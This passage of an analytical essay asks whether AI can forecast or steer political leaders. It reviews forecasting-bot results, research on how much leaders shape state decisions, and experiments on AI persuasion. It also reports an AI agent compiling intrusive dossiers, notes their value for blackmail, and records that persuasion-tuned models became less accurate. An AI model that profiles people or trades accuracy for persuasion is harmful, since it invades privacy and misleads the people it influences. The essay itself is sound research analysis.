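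| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

Bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus reported that the difference between them was no longer statistically significant in spring 2026. The makers of the ten highest-placed bots in its survey all used GPT-5.2 or later models in the same series. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. The quality of the bots matters more than their number, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

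These results do not show how well the bots predict leaders. The questions range from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol, and Metaculus breaks down the spring results by question format, not subject. Some questions did depend on officials' decisions, such as whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). Questions about a leader's decision usually have a yes-or-no answer. In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions but beat the professionals by 3.47 on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to rely on.

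A second comparison uses ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* still cited a 2024 ForecastBench paper as showing that models did substantially worse than expert humans. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the elite amateurs Tetlock's project had identified. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

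ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates the first kind from published data, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, which AI systems have an advantage in looking up. The second kind comes from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often requires a judgement about a single event. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the second kind, the first AI to do so.

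There are two good objections to calling this parity. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

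The other objection is that ForecastBench's market questions give forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In August 2026, Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A system that copied the price would therefore look like an elite forecaster. This matters for predicting leaders because an intelligence agency often has no market price to copy. There was no public market, for example, on whether Sadat would cross the canal.

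Still, AI systems have made significant progress in forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, midway through the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one such system, but the leaderboard is public.

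His explanation is that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it needs less of the intuitive judgement that humans rely on. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. For another, about the Pope's travel, it monitored Vatican newsletters. Neither required insight into a leader's character. The warnings about Ukraine in 2022 mostly did not require it either. A system that can read every procurement notice, train timetable and local newspaper in a country may detect preparations for an invasion earlier than a human analyst would.

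This approach should work best for decisions that many people have to prepare, such as an invasion, an election or a state visit, and worst for those that a leader can make alone and announce the same day, such as dismissing a minister or walking out of a negotiation. A digital twin ought to be most useful for these solo decisions, but its record with legislators and volunteers gives little reason to expect that.

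## How much the leader decides

In January 1762, Frederick the Great of Prussia was losing a war against Austria, France and Russia when the Russian empress Elizabeth, who detested him, died. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace within months. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) uses the episode to argue that individuals can redirect the history of a continent. But Peter's power had limits. His own guards helped depose him that July, partly because the peace had given up Russia's gains.

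Anyone who knew what Peter thought of Frederick could have predicted what Russia would do. In most governments, the leader's opinion is much less useful for predicting what the state will do, because other people have to agree, or at least obey.

### Two tests

People arguing about whether a leader mattered tend to confuse two questions. One is whether the outcome would have been different without the leader's action, and the other is whether another person in the same position would have acted differently. The political scientist Fred Greenstein separated them in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967).

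Peter's peace passes both tests. By contrast, when Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, his request had enormous consequences, but almost any president would have made it. Few other presidents would have risked their health on a speaking tour for the League of Nations, as Woodrow Wilson did, but the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles anyway.

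A profile of a leader can improve a forecast only if another person in the leader's place might have acted differently, and steering the leader is worthwhile only if the leader's action changes the outcome. For example, someone who persuades a president to back a bill that is certain to fail has steered the president but gained nothing.

### Between the leader's wish and the state's action

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, offered two alternatives to treating a government as a single rational person. One is the organisational model, in which governments act through large organisations that follow their own routines. Khrushchev's plan depended on secrecy, but Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, with little camouflage, so American analysts could recognise them in aerial photographs.

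In Allison's bargaining model, a policy results from a contest among officials with different interests, and may be one that none of them wanted. People often summarise the model as "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job predicts his advice.

On 27 October 1962, in one of the most dangerous events of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev had not made that decision, so nobody could have predicted it, even with a perfect profile of his character.

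Robert Jervis thought the bargaining model gave too much weight to officials' jobs. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing in Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recount his argument that officials' posts did not predict their positions on Berlin, the Korean War or Cuba. Disputes between departments were often about values the officials had brought with them. If Jervis was right, psychology still matters within institutions, but a profiler may have to study a dozen people instead of one.

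So the analyst first has to establish who decides. In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (1989), Charles Hermann and Margaret Hermann, who also developed leadership trait analysis, call this the "ultimate decision unit", meaning whoever can commit the government's resources in a way that no one else in the government can easily reverse. They distinguish three such units. For each, they identify one condition under which the analyst can concentrate on the people deciding, and another under which outside pressures also matter.

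| Who decides | Look mainly at the people deciding if | Look at outside pressures too if |
|---|---|---|
| One predominant leader | The leader ignores unwelcome advice and information | The leader is sensitive to advice and circumstances |
| A single group, such as a cabinet or politburo | Its members quickly agree | Its members disagree |
| A coalition of separate actors, none of whom can decide alone | Each can gain only at the others' expense | They can all gain from a deal |

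The decision unit can change from one decision to the next. An American president may make policy alone when answering an unexpected question at a press conference, but needs the Senate's consent for a treaty. Hermann and Hermann illustrate the predominant leader with a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln in cabinet: "the vote is eleven to one and the one has it".

They give Muammar Gaddafi and Fidel Castro as examples of leaders who ignored unwelcome information, and King Hussein of Jordan and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia as examples of leaders who were sensitive to it. Personality is a good guide to what Gaddafi and Castro would do, but a forecaster of Hussein or Kaunda must also know who was advising them and what their neighbours were threatening. This makes a profile harder to use for steering, because the leaders it predicts best are the ones who discount arguments they dislike. It would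 have been easier to encourage Castro in something he already believed than to change his mind. A leader who will listen to a persuader will probably listen to the persuader's opponents as well.

Mistaking one type of unit for another can ruin a forecast. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, American officials assumed that Ayatollah Khomeini decided everything. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues, 2001) argues that they were dealing with a coalition of militant clerics, moderates, the students and Khomeini, who were all using the hostages to compete for power. Iran's behaviour was erratic because no one faction could settle the matter. An analyst who tried to explain Iran's changes of course by studying Khomeini's sermons could have missed the power struggle that caused them.

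Beasley and colleagues report that the decision-unit framework matched what happened in 54 of 65 historical cases, or 83 percent. Specialists and graduate students applied the framework to cases whose outcomes they could look up, so these were not forecasts, and the cases were not a representative sample. On average, the students were confident in 85 percent of their coding choices when the framework fitted the case, compared with 45 percent when it didn't. The framework may work well when there is good information, or knowing the outcome may have made the coding feel easy.

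### What happens when leaders die

To measure how much leaders matter, a researcher would ideally replace some of them at random. Deaths from illness and accidents come close to this. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries since the Second World War, 105 of whom had died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, which a failing economy might have helped to provoke, and studied the 57 deaths from natural causes or accidents with enough data on economic growth. A leader's heart attack does not depend on last year's growth, so if growth changes unusually often after such deaths, the change of leader is the likely reason.

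Some of the changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. But growth fell about as often as it rose, and the average change was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if some of the leaders who died had been better than their successors and others worse.

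Jones and Olken therefore measured the size of the changes and ignored their direction. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, squared the difference, and divided it by the squared difference that ordinary fluctuations would produce. The average of these ratios, J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.312. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the size of the leader's effect is

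Effect = standard deviation of annual growth × √((J − 1) / years in each period)

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points, to growth each year. After ten years, the economy would be about 16 percent larger than under an average leader.

Jones and Olken also checked growth at dates five or six years before the deaths, when no leader had died. Growth did not change unusually then, so general instability in these economies is unlikely to explain the result.

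The effect came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points; Jones and Olken could not detect one in democracies. Among autocracies, it was particularly strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. It also seemed to be absent in the poorest countries, perhaps because their governments were too weak to carry out their leaders' orders. Persuading the ruler of a failing state might therefore change little outside the capital.

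Leaders' effects on growth are hard to detect because so much besides government affects it, and democratic leaders may still have changed policies that hardly affect growth. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died either, but wars are so rare that a sample of 57 deaths could easily miss an effect. An average effect also doesn't show which leaders were responsible. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant.

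In a second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the leader narrowly survived, using attempts between 1875 and 2004. The comparison is fair because whether an attempt succeeds often depends on chance. On 8 November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded behind where he had been speaking. According to Reason's *Kill Joy*, an earlier version of the study included 298 attempts and 59 successful assassinations. Moves towards democracy were 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

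Part of that gap could be due to the failed attempts, if autocrats who survive become more repressive. But either way, the result depends on a difference of inches or minutes in the attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that social forces decide everything.

Neither study measures the effect of steering a leader. A leader's death ends the influence of his whole character, and often that of most of his ministers, while a persuader may change only one decision. Changing one decision would usually matter less, but a single decision to go to war could matter more than ten years of economic policy.

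### Biographies and Jervis's objection

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, uses the biographies of more than 2,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004 to examine whether a leader's earlier life predicts how willing he is to fight. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were more likely to start military disputes and wars than those who had fought, and former rebels were more likely still. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, thought the book should have been unnecessary, since everyone knows that leaders matter in decisions about war. Few people would have guessed the finding about combat experience, however.

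The same biography can also have different effects under different institutions. In extremely autocratic states, and in states where civilians do not control the army, leaders with combat experience were more aggressive as well.

These differences are less useful for forecasting than they sound. On one measure of hawkishness, which combines leaders' traits, politics and experience, moving from the most dovish leader to the most hawkish roughly doubles the probability of starting a conflict, from about 3 percent to about 6 percent. That is a large effect for a historian comparing hundreds of leaders, but if a forecaster knows only that a leader is among the most hawkish, it is still very unlikely that the leader will start a conflict.

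Leaders are not randomly assigned to countries, either. A rebel who comes to power often inherits armed enemies and a disputed border, and a country that feels threatened may prefer a soldier as its leader. Horowitz and his colleagues can adjust for such differences where they have data, but they cannot observe what a less warlike leader would have done when facing the same enemies.

Jervis had spent decades studying how leaders think when he questioned, in a 2013 article, how much the differences between them matter. According to Casler and Yarhi-Milo, he looked at the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that nobody could clearly infer that differences between them explained much of American foreign policy.

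In *Leaders at War*, Elizabeth Saunders compared Kennedy with Lyndon Johnson to show that presidents with different beliefs about threats intervene abroad in different ways. But the two men did not face quite the same choice in Vietnam. By 1965 South Vietnam was close to collapse, and Johnson had to choose between sending large numbers of ground troops and probably losing the country. Kennedy died before he had to make that decision.

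One can instead compare a president with the most plausible rival for the job, as The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* (2017) does. The imagined rival at least faces the same circumstances. But it is easy to imagine a rival who confirms what one already thinks, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against such "counterfactuals of convenience". Forecasters could make better use of this comparison than historians. Before a decision, they can write down what they expect the leader to do and what they would expect from the most likely replacement. If the predictions are the same, the leader's profile adds nothing to the forecast.

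### The people around the leader

Elizabeth Saunders thinks elites constrain democratic leaders' decisions about war more than the threat of punishment by voters does. In Democracy Paradox's *Elizabeth Saunders on How Democracies Wage War and Make Peace* (2024), she objects to comparing autocratic elites with democratic voters, when democracies have elites too. Her book puts presidential advisers, legislators and military officers at the centre of American decisions about war, according to Stanford FSI's *The Insiders' Game* (2024). A general who publicly doubts a plan, or a senator who withholds support, can make it too politically risky for a president long before the public has formed a view. Elites don't always restrain presidents, though, and Saunders finds that they tend to push wartime policy in a hawkish direction, according to the Cato Institute's summary of her argument.

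The best measurements of advisers' influence come from records of meetings between American presidents and their advisers. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 such discussions from 1947 to 1988. They used biographical data to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was, then compared the composition of each meeting with what the president decided. The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 hostile and 248 cooperative.

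Hostile decisions were more common when hawks did more of the talking. Jost and colleagues found that a 0.1 increase in advisers' average hawkishness was associated with about 37 percent more hostile decisions, even when they compared only meetings under the same president. The result also held when they controlled for the number of people from each department, so the advisers' departments did not fully explain it. The president's own hawkishness had no statistically significant effect.

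Presidents may matter more than that last result suggests. The data include only eight presidents, too few to separate one man's beliefs from everything else that happened while he was in office. Presidents also choose most of their advisers and decide whom to invite to meetings. In 1965 Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues adjusted for each meeting's agenda, but a president who had already decided on a tough response could still have called in hawkish advisers to discuss it. Some of the apparent influence of advisers may therefore be the president's.

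Experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* suggest that groups are less likely to cancel out their members' individual biases than critics of political psychology have assumed.

Advisers make a leader harder to steer because they can point out the flaws in a bad argument, but they also give a persuader more people to approach. Someone who cannot reach the president may be able to reach a deputy who will speak in the meeting, and by Jost's figures, that deputy's views may well affect the decision.

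### Where one person decides

All these limits are weakest in personalist regimes. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that these regimes were more likely to start military conflicts than dictatorships run by a civilian party, whose leaders were about as restrained as democratic ones. Party colleagues could remove a leader for a failed war, but nobody in Baghdad was in a position to remove Saddam Hussein after he lost in Kuwait. Collective rule is not enough to prevent rash wars, though. Weeks found that military regimes were also more belligerent, and the Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 was a group of military officers.

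Democracies can come to resemble personalist regimes in some areas of policy. Goldgeier and Saunders argue in *The Unconstrained Presidency* that the checks on American presidents in foreign affairs had eroded long before Donald Trump used his freedom to leave the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, a ruling Saunders discusses with Kralev in *The Foreign Policy of an Imperial Presidency*.

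Trump's decisions on Iran in 2026 show how little an adviser's objection may matter. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside Trump's American regime change*, a review of a book by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, describes how the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed Trump in mid-February to join him in attacking Iran. Trump's senior advisers strongly criticized the Israeli case the next day, but the United States still went to war. Netanyahu appears to have steered Trump despite the advisers' objections, but Trump had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites the previous June, and nobody can say what he would have done without Netanyahu's pressure.

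A crisis can make a leader's personality matter more or less, depending on whether it leaves several reasonable courses or only one. Margaret Hermann expects personality to matter more when the stakes are high and the situation is ambiguous or unfamiliar, according to American Foreign Relations' *Decision Making*. But Good Authority cites Jervis's image of a room on fire, in which everyone runs for the door whatever their character. When Argentina invaded the Falklands, the British cabinet agreed from the start on the need to respond, and Beasley and colleagues found that analysing who held power in the cabinet added little. In October 1962 Kennedy could have bombed the missile sites, invaded Cuba, blockaded it or negotiated, and he had advisers in favour of each.

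Secrecy removes checks on a leader because people cannot object to a decision they don't know about. Nixon had Cambodia bombed from March 1969, the military falsified records to hide it, and most members of Congress did not find out until 1973. Secrecy also deprives forecasters of evidence. When Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 1971 to arrange Nixon's visit, most of the State Department did not know, so there was little preparation for an outsider to detect.

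Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because an American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. Officers may refuse an order they consider illegal, but the procedure is designed for speed, and land-based missiles could leave their silos within minutes of an order. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later said that in August 1974, as Nixon's presidency was ending, he told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no legal power to veto such orders. If Nixon had given one, the outcome would have depended on whether a few officers followed Schlesinger's improvised instruction or the official procedure.

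### What concentrated power does to a forecast

A simple calculation shows how institutions weaken a forecast about a leader. Suppose a government must choose between two options, a profile identifies the leader's preference correctly 80 percent of the time, and the state follows that preference 70 percent of the time. If these are independent, the forecaster is right when both hold, and also when both fail, because two errors cancel out in a choice between two options:

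0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

A profile that is right about the leader 80 percent of the time therefore predicts the outcome correctly only 62 percent of the time. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what the leader wanted would be right 70 percent of the time. A simple rule based on parties and past policy that is right 65 percent of the time would beat the profile.

If the state followed the leader 95 percent of the time, the same profile would give the right outcome 77 percent of the time. But concentrated power can also make the leader's preference harder to identify, so the most powerful leaders aren't necessarily the easiest to forecast. Parties and procedures limit what a leader can seriously consider, and they leave evidence in manifestos, budgets and recorded votes. The party label was a hard baseline for the digital twins of American legislators to beat because parties behave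 so consistently. A personalist ruler provides much less of this evidence. The way a politician talks can also change with the office, so a profile from his years as a minister may not fit him once he is a dictator.

A leader may also be misinformed in ways outsiders can't see. Casler and Yarhi-Milo mention reports that Putin's advisers hid the true state of the war in Ukraine from him because they feared him. To predict what such a leader will do, an analyst has to know both what he wants and what his subordinates have told him.

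Suppose, then, that the profile is right only 65 percent of the time about a leader whom the state almost always follows.

| Profile identifies the preference | State follows the leader | Forecast of the outcome is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 62% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 77% |
| 65% | 95% | 63.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

The forecaster is hardly better off than with the constrained leader. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are probably not independent. For instance, institutions are more likely to block an eccentric preference than a conventional one, and leaders often don't propose what they expect others to block. But the example shows why a dictator's importance doesn't make him easy to predict.

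Concentrated power makes steering a leader more effective, even if it doesn't help a forecaster. Suppose a persuader raises the probability that a leader prefers an attack from 20 to 60 percent. If the state follows the leader 70 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the probability of an attack rises from 38 to 54 percent, a gain of 16 points. If the state follows 95 percent of the time, it rises from 23 to 59 percent, a gain of 36 points, which is more than twice as large. The persuader would lose some of that advantage if finding the right argument required an accurate profile of the leader, since leaders with concentrated power are hard to profile.

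## Whether AI persuades better when it knows the person

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on members of the public, and most of it suggests that knowing the person adds little to AI's ability to persuade them. A diplomat who wants a president to sign a fishing agreement can study the president for months, or can argue for the agreement and answer objections as they come up. Only the first method needs a good profile. If AI persuades mainly by the second, the poor record of profiles and digital twins is less reassuring than it seems, because a leader nobody can predict might still respond to a good argument.

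### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, supported the work, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader and didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, to show how much ratings would change without persuasion.

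The champion debaters practised beforehand and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They received the topics a week in advance and were paid £140 an hour.

| The AI's opponents | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
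| Professional canvassers asking for donations | 14.7 |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. In the third, the canvassers moved them 6.9 points, about half as much as the AI.

The last row of the table comes from the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in earlier research, so its lead may partly reflect good instructions. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may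 not be a good guide to larger donations. They are an even weaker guide to whether a political leader would sign a treaty.

Hackenburg and other researchers had already compared 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which *Science* published in 2025. AISI reports over 76,000 participants and Simon more than 42,000. The counts probably differ because many people took part more than once. The average shift in opinion was about 10 points. Conversations worked 41 to 52 percent better than a single written message from the same model, an advantage of roughly three points. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent.

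Those two studies used policy questions, on which many people have only loose opinions. Lin and colleagues tried to change something harder, support for candidates, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they had AI models talk with voters and argue for one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, which may be why they were harder to move. A head of government's views on a central policy are probably closer to an American's view of Trump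 than to a volunteer's view of a proposal he has barely considered.

The AI's lead over humans is also recent. Tadepalli cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### More claims in less time

To find out why the AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to remove its advantage. They gave the debaters a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. This narrowed the gap a little, but making the AI slower and briefer narrowed it much more. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second. The researchers limited one version to about 55 words and delayed its replies by 92 seconds, close to what the debaters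 managed. That version did 4.2 points worse than the normal AI and was level with the coached debaters.

The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no further difference between humans and AI.

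The 89 percent figure describes group averages, which are much less noisy than individual results. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims by itself, since the slower AI wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting. But the explanation fits the other evidence well. In the *Science* experiments, models that included more facts were more persuasive, and Lin and colleagues found that their models relied more on facts and evidence than on psychological technique.

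Attention to the individual seems to have helped human persuaders surprisingly little. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is not a controlled test, but it doesn't support the idea that understanding the listener is the key to persuasion.

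Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that appeals to this particular listener. If the third reason is right, a persuader can make up for a poor profile by using more arguments. Suppose that each argument has a probability *p* of being one that appeals to the listener. With *n* independent arguments,

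Chance that at least one appeals = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an argument chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of success, 12 arguments have a 72 percent chance and 37 have a 98 percent chance. Real arguments overlap, so making more of them would help less than this. Still, a perfect profile would greatly help someone who could make only one argument, but it would add almost nothing for someone who could make 37.

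This matters for leaders because they have little time. A president may listen to a foreign envoy's proposal for two minutes, and the AI's ability to write 294 words in a second is of little use there. The AI keeps more of its advantage in writing, because six messages of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, an ordinary length for a briefing paper.

### What personal details add

The best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to the person is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and colleagues. They had 900 Americans debate online against either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question in three short timed rounds. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

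When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates against a human without them. Between two otherwise evenly matched persuaders, that advantage would mean winning 64 percent (1.81/2.81) of the contests that don't end in a tie. Without the details, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the humans. Humans who received the same details didn't detectably benefit.

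Other experiments found little or no benefit from personalisation. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4's messages on 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's characteristics moved opinions by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the *Science* experiments, personalisation added less than one point on average.

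The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. The 81 percent figure compares a tailored AI with an untailored human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the personal details. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing the same AI with and without those details, as the other two studies did. Salvi's results also show a smaller gain on that comparison.

Salvi's study was also small for its design. It divided participants among twelve combinations of human or AI opponent, with or without personal details, and three types of topic, with about 75 people in each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the headline result runs from a 26 percent to a 161 percent increase in the odds. A study of this size will usually miss a small effect, and when it does find a statistically significant one, the estimate is likely to be too high. The *Science* experiments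 were large enough to measure an effect of half a point.

The format may also have mattered. Three timed rounds leave room for only a few arguments, so the choice of argument matters more than in a long conversation full of facts. But Hackenburg and Margetts used single messages, where the choice should matter most, and tailoring did not make them more persuasive. Perhaps personal details help an AI more when it is interpreting what someone has just said than when it is writing to someone who hasn't spoken. That would explain why the two results differ, but the difference could also be due to chance.

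A fourth study, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), suggests that tailoring can work when it is based on data about what persuades whom. Tappin and colleagues tested many messages about a policy, then used the results to pick the best message for each type of person. For one of two policies, this beat other ways of choosing messages by 70 percent or more. But they found no further gain from using more than one fact about each person. Tailoring messages to presidents this way would require testing them on other presidents, and there are too few for that.

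A wrong profile can be worse than none. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correctly tailored message gains 4 points over a good general one, and a wrongly tailored message loses 3. If the profile is right with probability *a*,

Average gain from tailoring = 4a − 3(1 − a)

Using a profile helps on average only if the profile is right more than 3/7, or 43 percent, of the time. In a conversation, a persuader who notices a mistake and changes course might lose only 1 point, and then the profile would have to be right more than 20 percent of the time. Profiles are therefore safer to use in a conversation than in a letter.

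All these experiments used thin profiles, mostly a few demographic facts and sometimes opinions. An AI could know far more about a president. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent using only sources anyone can query online matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. It answered intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, whose median estimate was that a dossier represented 30 hours of human work. The agent occasionally found evidence of affairs and hidden relatives, and it worked out one man's address from an email domain that contained his house number and an abbreviation of his street name.

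At that price, a persuader may as well have a dossier, even if it adds only half a point. But knowing where a minister lives or who his half-sister is doesn't show which argument for a fishing agreement he will accept. Knowing about an affair is more useful for blackmail, which takes little persuasive skill. A list of friends and relatives might help someone reach him through a person he trusts.

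It is also unclear whether a deeper psychological profile would help much more. If a volunteer's 500 honest answers improved digital twins so little, an AI will probably struggle to use a leader's speeches to find the argument most likely to persuade them.

An AI can also form an impression of someone while talking to them. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of research with over 80,000 participants, reports that AI models can infer things about people. If a model can infer someone's concerns from a few replies, it has less need for a profile made beforehand. But correctly guessing a person's traits doesn't by itself make an argument more persuasive, as the small gains from supplying accurate personal details show.

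### Persuading without a forecast

Suppose an AI is preparing messages for the diplomat with the fishing agreement. It begins by citing export income, better relations with the neighbouring country and the protection of fish stocks. The president replies that the coastal towns will lose jobs. The AI drops these points, supplies evidence from ports that signed similar agreements, and suggests a compensation fund. The president says a fund would look like a bribe so close to an election, and the AI proposes announcing it afterwards.

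The AI only had to recognise each objection and have an answer to it, which is much easier than predicting objections. If the president has one of eight equally likely main concerns, a guess made in advance is right one time in eight. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will identify the concern, since each answer halves the possibilities. A single open question is enough if the president answers frankly.

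This method has worked on the public in research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and then had GPT-4 respond to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. As Linch points out, the study had no human persuaders for comparison. But the AI reduced belief by responding to the evidence participants gave it, without a theory of why people with their personalities believe in conspiracies.

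However, AI's edge over people doesn't seem to come from adapting to replies. The slowed-down AI in AISI's experiments could still respond to its partner, yet it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Conversation persuaded better than a single message in the *Science* study, perhaps because the model could adapt, or perhaps simply because it had room for more facts. Human diplomats also adapt well to replies, but an AI can have a well-researched answer ready for far more of the possible objections.

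A persuader can also learn only so much from replies. The president may hide his real objection, for example that his brother-in-law owns a fishing fleet, and reject every answer to the one he gives instead. He may also reply politely and do nothing. A persuader can find out within minutes whether an argument has worked on volunteers, but may have to wait months to see whether a president acts. If the first message offends him, the persuader may never get to send a second, and so still has good reason to want a profile.

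Forecasting matters most when the persuader tries to steer a leader indirectly, by changing a belief and leaving the leader to draw the conclusion. A foreign government might convince a ruler that his neighbour is preparing an attack, hoping he will negotiate, but he might attack first instead. To know which he would do, the government would need the type of prediction that profilers have struggled to make. Asking openly for negotiations is safer, because the leader's reply shows whether the argument is working.

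So a bad profile limits prediction more than it limits persuasion, at least when the persuader wants something specific, can ask for it directly and gets several chances to reply. The secret manipulation people tend to imagine when they worry about AI and presidents often meets none of those conditions.

### Persuasive and less accurate

In the *Science* experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on providing information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

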